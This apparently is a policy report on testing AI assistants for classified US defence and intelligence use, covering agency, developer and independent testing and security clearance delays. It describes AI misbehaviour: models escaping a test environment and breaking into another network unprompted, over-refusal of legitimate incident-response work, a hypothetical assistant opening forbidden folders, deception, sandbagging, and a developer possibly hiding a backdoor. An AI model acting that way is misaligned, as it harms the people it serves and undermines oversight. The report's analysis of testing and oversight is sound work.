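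An office under this pressure can get a good result without falsifying anything by running fewer tests. Suppose the invented assistant opens the other team's folder 7% of the time. In 200 runs the testers would almost certainly catch it, but in 20 runs they would have about a 23% chance of seeing no failures. The office could also define failure more narrowly, so that it covers invented citations but not opening the other team's folder.

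The military has had this problem before. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 over concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that lawmakers were not getting the information they needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The office's supporters still cite the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, two weapons whose missions the Army knew very well.

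The AI office has a similar structural conflict. Its officials told GAO that the Responsible AI division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Since August 2025, the whole office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy defense secretary. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the office has since refocused on carrying out Hegseth's AI strategy.

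Supporters of testing by the user reply that commanders bear the consequences of failure. A developer that supplies a bad model loses a contract, and an outside tester who misses a fault loses some reputation, but a commander can lose soldiers. Commanders also bear the consequences of delay, which outside testers may ignore. If the current tool is worse than the new model, waiting for a perfect test can get people killed. Hegseth made this argument about weapons in general in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

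The reply works best for faults that users can see. Soldiers soon find out that a rifle jams, and they complain. An assistant that overstates its evidence produces a fluent report, and the analyst may never learn that it was wrong. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to the machine. These faults may also harm people other than the user, such as the crew of a ship that the navy boards by mistake, or the team whose files the assistant opened.

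NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and the law, but it doesn't make them similarly responsible for the quality of their tests. A commander can follow orders by fielding an untested model on time, but would have to justify delaying it for two months to investigate a 7% failure rate.

An agency could reduce the conflict of interest by separating its testers from the people who chose the model, and by having someone outside the agency approve the definition of failure and the number of runs before the tests begin. The NSA and the intelligence director could write both rules into their standard methods. The agency's own staff would still supply the scenarios and read the secret transcripts, but could no longer lower the standard after seeing the results.

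## The view that the developers' cleared staff should do the testing

An agency's testers may find that an assistant opens the wrong folder in 7% of runs, but they usually can't retrain it, whereas the developer can. The developer also has earlier versions of the model for comparison, records of how it trained each one, and staff who test models full time. Any of those staff with clearances could test the model on the classified network and take problems to the colleagues who can fix them.

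Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this kind of knowledge in January 2026, when the company and the Pentagon were negotiating limits on military use of Claude. In an email quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding how its models behave, including their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Commanders know their missions, but the developer probably knows better than they do where the model tends to fail.

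A developer can help when a model wrongly refuses prompts. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention noticed that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. On a classified network, the developer would need someone with a clearance just to look at the refused prompts.

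In the shipping example, the developer could only guess at the cause from a count of failures. A cleared engineer could read the transcripts in the SCIF and notice that the model checks whether it can open a folder and, if it can, assumes it has permission. Once a reviewer had approved the description, the engineer could rebuild the case on the low side with invented files and confirm that the model makes the same mistake there. Uncleared colleagues could then train a better version without learning anything about the real ship.

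This would take a while because, according to the court, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The agency would then have to test the replacement. The agency could correct the folder permissions itself in an afternoon, but the model might make the same mistake elsewhere.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the most detailed public plan for cleared developer staff. The company published it on February 28, the day after it reached the deal.

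OpenAI wrote that its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It would also run the safeguards around the model, which it calls the "safety stack", and keep "full discretion" over them. These include classifiers, which OpenAI would operate and update to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would not supply models without guardrails or safety training.

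The company promised two kinds of cleared staff. "Forward-deployed" engineers, who usually work alongside a customer to get a product running, would help the government. Safety and alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as people intend, would be "in the loop". Of everyone in the plan, the researchers come closest to being behavioral testers.

OpenAI did not explain what "in the loop" means. The researchers might read transcripts in a SCIF every day, or work at headquarters and answer an occasional question. OpenAI also said they would "help improve systems over time", which would be hard without some knowledge of how the systems perform. It did not say how many engineers or researchers there would be.

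The only contract wording OpenAI has published deals with what the Pentagon may use the models for. It does not mention cleared staff, the safety stack or the cloud. Those terms may appear elsewhere in the contract, but outsiders have only OpenAI's summary of them. The published wording mentions testing once, when it cites the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. The directive would not cover an assistant that writes intelligence assessments, and it does not assign the testing to OpenAI.

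The classifiers would not do the job of a behavioral evaluation either, because they are meant to detect forbidden uses, such as an official asking the model to track Americans. An assistant that invents a source for a lawful assessment crosses none of the three red lines. The cleared researchers would be well qualified to measure how often that happens, but OpenAI did not say they would measure it.

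On March 2, OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services under this agreement and would need a new agreement to do so. If the shipping assistant belonged to one of those agencies, OpenAI's researchers would have no role there under the February deal. In May the NSA was still waiting for chips that could run the newest versions of ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have made a separate agreement since. If it has, the agreement's terms on cleared staff are not public.

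The announcement also described more of a plan than a working system. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. It is unconfirmed whether the cleared researchers have started work.

In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He runs a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his criticism is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

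### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic, however, said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, that it cannot access Claude or see how people use it once the Pentagon deploys the model in a classified environment. According to the brief, the company has "no back door or remote kill switch", its staff cannot log in to change or stop a running model, and it can influence the model's behavior only before deployment.

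According to the district court, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. It includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block requests or affect what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The company banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

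OpenAI had reason to stress how much it would see, because it was defending a controversial deal. Anthropic was answering a charge that it might sabotage military systems, so it gained by stressing how little it could see or do. Anthropic's account has better support, because the government had a strong reason to contradict it in court and, according to the judge, offered no evidence against it.

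The same court record contains the clearest public description of anyone testing the behavior of a commercial model for the Pentagon. Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model due for deployment before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

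So the Pentagon does test behavior, at least before deployment. But the court did not report how many prompts the testers use, what counts as a failure, or how Claude performed. Tests of this kind could catch an invented source, but they might miss an assistant that opens a forbidden folder halfway through a long task, unless the testers also gave it tools and files to work with.

The cloud providers may not be neutral testers. Anthropic disclosed in its brief that Amazon Web Services and Google each own at least 10% of its stock. Amazon's cloud was part of the first publicly announced classified deployment of Claude. If Amazon is one of the testers, it is helping to evaluate the product of a company it partly owns.

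After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency granted clearances to some of Anthropic's staff and gave the company a top secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. Anthropic did not say in its brief how many of its staff are cleared, and no major developer appears to have published such a number. According to the brief, a cleared Anthropic engineer could work with a deployed model only if the Pentagon granted access and oversaw the work. A few engineers may therefore have seen some of how the Pentagon uses Claude, even if the company as a whole cannot see it.

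### The government's account and the court cases

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's case in a memo on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. The Pentagon, he said, would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which is why two courts have ruled on the dispute.

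In the California case, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a model's behavior before delivering it. On August 27 the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. The judge noted that the official record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own pre-deployment tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases.

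On September 25, the appeals court in Washington, ruling under the other law, sided with the Pentagon two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions, Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no evidence of malice.

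The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch.

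The remaining fear, that a developer might hide something in a model before delivery, is a serious problem for the view that developers should do the testing. If the fear is reasonable, the developer's own tests cannot relieve it, because the people who might have hidden the behavior would also be looking for it. The government's testers would have trouble finding the behavior too. If only one request in 10,000 triggers it, 200 ordinary runs have about a 2% chance of revealing it.

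The fear also applies to other companies. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a brief in which the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government and argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. On that reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement looks riskier than Anthropic's, since OpenAI planned to keep running and updating safeguards after deployment.

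### Google, xAI and a comparison

Google reached a deal in late April that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified settings for any lawful purpose. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full terms are classified and that the public details come from an unnamed source. 9to5Google reported that Google agreed to help adjust its "safety settings and filters at the government's request" and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's discretion over its own safeguards. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized Google for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

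None of these reports describes what Google's staff can observe. A company with no veto might still be allowed to read logs. Staff access matters more because of the clause on filters. If an agency has Google loosen a filter, its version of Gemini no longer matches the one Google tested for the public, so someone should test it again. Google's staff would be obvious candidates, but no public account describes them as having that job.

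Even less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware counts it among the companies that have given the Pentagon broad classified access, and Fortune (2026) reported that it accepted contract terms similar to Google's. No public source appears to describe what xAI can see.

| Developer | Where the model runs | Cleared staff present? | What they can see | Who may change the model or its safeguards |
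|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cloud only | Promised: engineers and safety researchers, number unknown | Enough to check its red lines, it says; details unknown | OpenAI claimed full discretion over safeguards in February; NSPM-11 may now limit this |
| Anthropic | Partners' platforms on government systems | Only if the Pentagon lets them in | No prompts, risk scores or view of use | Anthropic can train a replacement, but the Pentagon must approve it for use |
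| Google | Classified settings; details unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google adjusts filters at the government's request |
| xAI | Classified settings; details unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The OpenAI row covers the February agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's models on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, came under a separate arrangement. The Anthropic row covers the arrangement before the Pentagon began removing Claude.

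### NSPM-11's rule on vendors

Three months after the break with Anthropic, the White House put a rule limiting vendors' control into NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

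It is unclear whether the memorandum's approval clause applies only to modifying a system. If so, a company could not keep an off switch even with permission. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), summarizes the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. This summary applies the approval clause to all three actions and omits the word "materially". Where the two differ, the memorandum's wording should prevail.

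Because the rule covers what a company is able to do, a company can break it without intending harm. Anthropic's classified deployment, as the company describes it, would already have complied. OpenAI's is harder to judge. If its classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has some power to prevent use, and each update could count as a modification. The Pentagon may regard the contract as its approval, or the two sides may have changed their arrangement since June. Neither side appears to have explained publicly how the February terms fit the rule.

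Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, a penalty the Council on Foreign Relations calls the "backstop". They can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore drop a company as a supplier but keep working with it on tests.

The rule restricts changing a model, not testing it. A cleared engineer changes nothing by reading transcripts or by running the shipping scenario on a separate copy of the assistant. Retraining the model that analysts use would need approval, as would any material change to its safeguards. A few tests could also fall under the rule. A large batch of runs on the live system might slow it down and so "degrade" it, and some capability evaluations involve training the model further. Testers can avoid both problems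 by using a separate copy.

So the rule does not stop developers from testing their models on classified networks, but it does not help them either. The public text gives developers no right to enter, read transcripts or hear about failures. The White House also did not say whether a new classifier or new standing instructions count as a "material" change, who must retest the system after an approved one, or who should do the monitoring that controllability requires. Another section encourages "joint AI red-team exercises" with companies, but as part of a program to secure American AI technology, so these exercises might not test how an assistant treats its users.

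### A supplier testing its own product

The obvious objection is that a developer should not evaluate its own product. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and a bad test result could endanger a contract of that size. The developer's staff might also choose scenarios they know the model handles well, without meaning to bias the results.

A developer that has seen the shipping scenario can also train the model to leave that folder alone in all 200 runs. The same model might still open personnel files that it has no reason to read. The Pentagon's manual calls for hidden test data, which cannot exist if the developer's own staff write and run every test.

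Developers sometimes give a customer bad news about their own products. Anthropic told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and it did not back down when Hegseth threatened to cut it off. But the Pentagon saw Anthropic's limits as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations. A customer that has not seen the test results may have trouble telling a technical warning from a policy preference, especially when the developer has both.

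Michael complained in writing that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, and later explained that this referred to an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or had a legal or moral concern. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Asking whether a model is good enough for a particular operation is a large part of a tester's job. If the customer may treat that question as hostility, cleared employees will be slower to ask it.

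The customer can also shut out the developer's staff. After Trump's order in February, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, though the district court blocked Trump's order a month later. An agency's own testers can keep their access even after their superiors overrule them.

Secrecy weakens the developer's position further. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms. But its cleared staff would first have to see the violation, and the executives making the decision would need permission to hear about it. Executives would also need permission to hear about a serious fault that a researcher found in a secret transcript.

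Developers' cleared staff are therefore better suited to explaining failures than to deciding whether a model passes. The agency could write the scenarios, keep some of them secret from the developer, set the pass mark and count the failures. It could then show the failed transcripts to the developer's cleared engineers, who are most likely to work out what went wrong. This arrangement would be dependable only if the contract guaranteed the engineers access to those transcripts, which none of the terms made public so far do.

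## The view that independent assessors should do the testing

An agency that has to field a new model within 30 days hopes it will pass its tests, and so does the company selling it. If only they test the model, everyone who defines and counts its failures would prefer to find few. An outside assessor has less to lose from a bad result.

Outsiders also notice different things. In the shipping example, the agency's testers might check citations carefully because analysts have complained about them, but never look at which folders the assistant opens. The developer's engineers might check the folders but accept a one-sided summary because they have never written an intelligence assessment. An assessor who had tested similar assistants at five other agencies would probably have seen both mistakes before. Outside auditors from GAO, for example, found the missing requirements in Pentagon AI projects.

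AI developers accept part of this argument. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, thinks third-party assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. It also warns that few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely.

### Federally funded research centers

The most likely candidates are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government funds these centers under long contracts, but outside organizations, mostly universities and nonprofits, run them. Gallo (2026) reports in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* that 12 agencies sponsor 41 FFRDCs, which did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are all FFRDCs, so the case for testing by the Energy Department's laboratories is partly a case for FFRDCs.

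Federal rules let a center see more than an ordinary contractor can, including sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data. They also give it access to agency staff and buildings. In return, the center must be objective and independent, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose all its activities to its sponsor. It can't use its special access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts, and it can work for other agencies only if the private sector can't do the work. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs six of the centers, adds that they cannot manufacture products, so they have no AI models of their own to sell.

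A tester of the shipping assistant would need, roughly, a desk in the agency's SCIF, the transcripts, and the developer's technical data. The centers are also exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, which should help them recruit AI researchers.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow introduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published a detailed plan in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* on October 9, 2026. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both helps set the secret hacking benchmark and applies it, with no check from outside the government.

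Under Liu's plan, the NSA, Treasury and CISA would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign it to an FFRDC, and the developer would give that center access. The center's staff would test the model on isolated computers, keep full logs, and write a classified report rating it on each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision, but would have to base it on the center's record. Liu's precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

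Liu names four centers, all sponsored by the Pentagon:

| Center | Run by | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | $1,432 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $1,361 million |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | $147 million |
| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | $85 million |

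Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year, which is at least twice CAISSI's annual budget, and $20–50 million a year after that. Liu estimates that the work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, with 20 to 30 spent running 15 to 30 evaluations and the rest spent on secure infrastructure and reports, but calls this estimate "very general and hypothetical". At that rate, each evaluation would take at least one staff-year, so a center would need a dozen or more people working full time to finish one in 30 days.

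Congress limits how much work the Pentagon can buy from its centers each year, currently to 6,053 staff-years. Liu's program would use less than 1% of that. However, according to Gallo, Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was already well above the limit and that they were postponing work to later years. AI testing would therefore probably displace other work. The limit does not apply to work for other agencies, so the CIA could pay a center to test its assistant without using any of the allowance.

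Under the plan, the centers would run capability evaluations. They would measure hacking ability and perhaps check whether a model's safeguards survive repeated attempts to break them. They would test the model as the developer supplied it, without any agency's instructions, tools or files. An agency could separately ask the same center to test how the agency's own assistant behaves on the agency's network. The contract, clearances and secure rooms would be useful for that, but someone would have to write the test scenarios.

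The centers have published some work on testing AI. In 2024, the Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI jointly published advice on evaluating language models for cybersecurity tasks. In 2025, MITRE researchers released OCCULT, a set of tests of how well these models can help carry out cyberattacks. Both publications concern the models' capabilities. Liu also credits the centers with classified work on hacking and machine learning, which outsiders cannot judge.

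### Private evaluators

Scale AI, which the Pentagon hired in 2024 to build a framework for testing language models, has some documented experience with classified networks. The company announced in 2023 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using its Donovan software on a classified network. This shows that Scale can get a product onto such a network, but not how many of its testers have clearances.

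In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the roughly 30 models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

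DualChem is partly a behavioral test, because it also measures which questions a model will answer. Models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. An intelligence agency would also want to know whether its assistant's refusals depend on risk and benefit, though this is complicated by the fact that many alarming questions are part of an analyst's job. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the company could easily build more such tests in any field the government chose. A test of an assistant that opens files and sends messages would be harder to build than a set of questions, though Scale may well be able to do it.

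Scale is less independent than an FFRDC. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Scale also sells AI software to the military. It could still be a good contractor for writing tests, but it would be a poor choice to judge models from Meta or Meta's rivals.

Apollo Research, which specializes in testing whether AI models deceive people, has the most relevant expertise. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), Apollo urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to test whether models lie about their actions, deliberately underperform, or secretly use off-limits tools. It recommended that agencies decide in advance what results they expect, and that the Pentagon write acceptable failure rates into prototype contracts. Testing would begin with unclassified information and low stakes, then move gradually to more sensitive work.

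Apollo's recommendations do not mention cleared staff, and it is unconfirmed whether the organization has any. If it has none, it could write scenarios on an unclassified network for an FFRDC's cleared staff to adapt and run. Apollo would not see the transcripts, so the FFRDC would also need people who could tell a deceptive answer from a confused one.

### The argument over secret standards

The companies whose models the government reviews have had more influence on the rules than independent experts have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft of the August framework and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked that the government not interfere when they compare versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed. Axios reported that officials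 from more than one office would take part in the reviews. This makes the NSA director's double role somewhat less worrying, but all the officials work for the same administration.

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Mark Warner, one of the signers, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), so he could presumably read such an annex. No answer appears to be public. In October, two Democratic senators were still asking officials about the industry's influence on the framework, according to Semafor's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*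 (Gold, 2026).

The senators' letter is mostly about restrictions on releasing models, but it describes an incident that makes a good case for behavioral testing. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. The victim then had to investigate with a Chinese model, because an American one refused too much of the work. A hacking benchmark could have shown that the OpenAI models were able to break in, but not that they would do it unprompted or that the American model would wrongly refuse to help the victim.

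Other critics want the administration to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. One of the records is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered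 Models", dated July 31.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, although a White House official had implied in August that it was unclassified. Either officials consider part of the framework classified after all, or they have classified it since.

### Reasons for secrecy

The administration has not clearly explained why the whole framework must be secret. In *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not tell whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts.

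The security argument for hiding the benchmark is good, although it comes from commentators. Campus Technology points out that detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to improve their own systems. Hickok (2026), who otherwise criticizes the secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Published questions also lose their value as a test once developers train on them.

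These arguments apply more to the test itself than to the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the framework to export controls, for which the government has long published technical limits, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise announce which hacking abilities trigger a review without publishing the test questions. A precise threshold might still help someone build a model that stays just below it, which is a reason to describe the abilities in general terms.

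Behavioral standards should be easier to publish, because an attacker learns very little from a rule that an assistant must not open files outside its case, or may do so in no more than one run in 1,000. The test scenarios should stay secret. Results may need the most protection, because a foreign intelligence service would want to know, for example, that an assistant breaks its rules when an analyst is in a hurry.

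### How independent the centers would be

The four centers that Liu names depend for most of their work on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Liu admits that they are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a big improvement on letting the NSA check itself. That is probably right for the hacking benchmark, but a center testing an assistant that the Pentagon has bought and wants to use would be working for the buyer.

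The way the Pentagon oversees the centers makes this worse. Its under secretary for research and engineering maintains the FFRDC program and sets the policies for overseeing it. That official, Emil Michael, also oversees the AI office responsible for speeding up adoption, and in March he called Anthropic hostile. A center's staff would know this when writing a report on Claude or the model replacing it.

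Centers have long contracts, so one unwelcome report threatens them less than it would a company bidding for its next contract. The contracts can run for five years and are renewable, and RAND has run the Air Force's center since 1946. GAO found in 2019 that conflict-of-interest policies at five Pentagon centers met the rules, but all five were study and analysis centers, and none of Liu's four is. The restriction on competing with industry applies only to a center, not to its parent organization, and parents such as MIT and Carnegie Mellon can take research money from AI companies.

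Testing could be more independent if a department other than the Pentagon sponsored it. Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs every year since 1993, so a new center dedicated to AI testing would have to belong to another department unless Congress lifted the ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC under Commerce that would evaluate models, among other work. Commerce does not run the military's assistants, so it has less reason to want them to pass. But White House influence over Commerce's current testing center has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

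Liu concedes that adding an assessor takes time. The Pentagon would have to issue a task order, the center would have to set up the model, and the agency would have to wait for the report. The Pentagon's eight vendors could supply 32 new models a year, slightly more than the 30 evaluations at the top of Liu's initial range, and each agency's version of an assistant would need its own behavioral tests. Centers of the proposed size could not do all of this testing. They could test the assistants that can do the most harm, such as one that proposes targets, and spot-check the tests that agencies run themselves.

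Even a thorough outside test may change nothing if only the agency buying the model sees the result. Under Liu's plan, the reports go to the sponsoring agency and the NSA director, and a center has no duty to tell anyone else. Hickok notes that the executive order gives GAO no role and does not require unclassified summaries for Congress. De Mooy suggests annual public statistics on the reviews, and a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general when the reviewing agency fails to report. For classified assistants, the simplest change would be to also send each report to the congressional intelligence or armed services committees, which already handle secret material. An agency could still field an assistant that opened the wrong folder in 7% of runs, but it might have to explain the decision to Congress.

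## Whether enough competent people can be cleared

The intelligence agencies have cleared staff, but probably few of them have ever tested a language model for deception. CAISSI, the developers and most outside assessors have people who know how to do this testing, but few of them are cleared. People who want the NSA or the agencies using the models to do the testing can argue that it is easier to teach evaluation to cleared staff than to clear experienced evaluators, while people who prefer CAISSI, the developers or independent assessors can argue the reverse.

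Either approach could work given a few years. But the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so it matters which is quicker.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, found that the government has no way to bring in outside experts fast enough for an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI helped write the report, which draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits. Staffing a testing program is easier because an agency can do it in advance, so the finding only partly applies.

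### From sponsor to SCIF

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency sponsors the person by certifying that the job requires access to secrets. A company can put forward its own staff only if it has classified work for them and a clearance for the company itself.
2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and gives fingerprints.
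3. Investigators check records and, for a top secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them.
4. An adjudicator, an official who weighs the findings against government-wide guidelines, grants or denies the clearance.
5. If the job involves compartmented intelligence, the agency that controls the intelligence must separately approve access. The NSA and the CIA normally require a polygraph test too.
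6. The person gets an account on the network and a desk in a SCIF.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of the investigations. It also makes 85% of the government's national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

When a SCIF has no free desks, an agency can't put classified computers in an ordinary office instead. Somebody has to build or convert a room, and an accrediting official has to approve it. NIST says CAISI has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco but does not say whether either has a SCIF. There seem to be no public figures on how many SCIF desks are free anywhere.

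### How long it takes

The best official figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, groups most clearances at the secret level under "moderate risk" and those at the top secret level under "high risk". Figures for contractors' employees come from a DCSA presentation, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a job and news site for people with clearances.

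| | Cases counted | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole executive branch, January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| The council's target | Fastest 90% | 40 days | 75 days |
| Contractors' employees, April–June 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |

A new CAISI or NSA employee would belong in the top row, and an engineer at OpenAI or a researcher at MITRE in the bottom one. Part of the gap between the rows exists because the top row leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which would raise its average. For contractors, the decision takes longer than the investigation. A top secret case takes 20 days for paperwork, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication.

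All these figures cover only the time up to the adjudicator's decision. They leave out the time it takes to get into a compartment, to find a desk, or for a company to get its own clearance. Anthropic and some of its staff got their clearances after 18 months of vetting.

The average wait in top secret cases fell by about a third in six months, from 220 days in the summer of 2025. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable, because GAO found that much of the data agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated how long cases took.

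The improvement may not last. DCSA's unfinished investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council expects this increase to slow future cases.

DCSA hopes that AI will help. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that an official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that staff then review. Particular checks may now take hours instead of months, but the average top secret investigation still took 82 days that spring.

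Mistakes on forms add a little more delay. In the spring, investigators rejected 2.9% of submissions for reasons such as missing fingerprints, and these rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

### Starting before the final decision

About 80% of people going through vetting start work before it is finished, though this estimate is based on data from only about half of agencies. They start after a preliminary determination that the early checks look good enough, which in spring 2026 took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones. Starting work does not by itself give them access to classified information, but a new tester could spend the months before clearance writing test scenarios with invented files on an unclassified network.

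An agency can grant an interim clearance once the early checks come back clean, and withdraw it if the investigation turns up a problem. The clearance gives access to secrets but usually not to compartmented intelligence, so it would be more useful for testing a logistics assistant on a secret network than for the shipping case.

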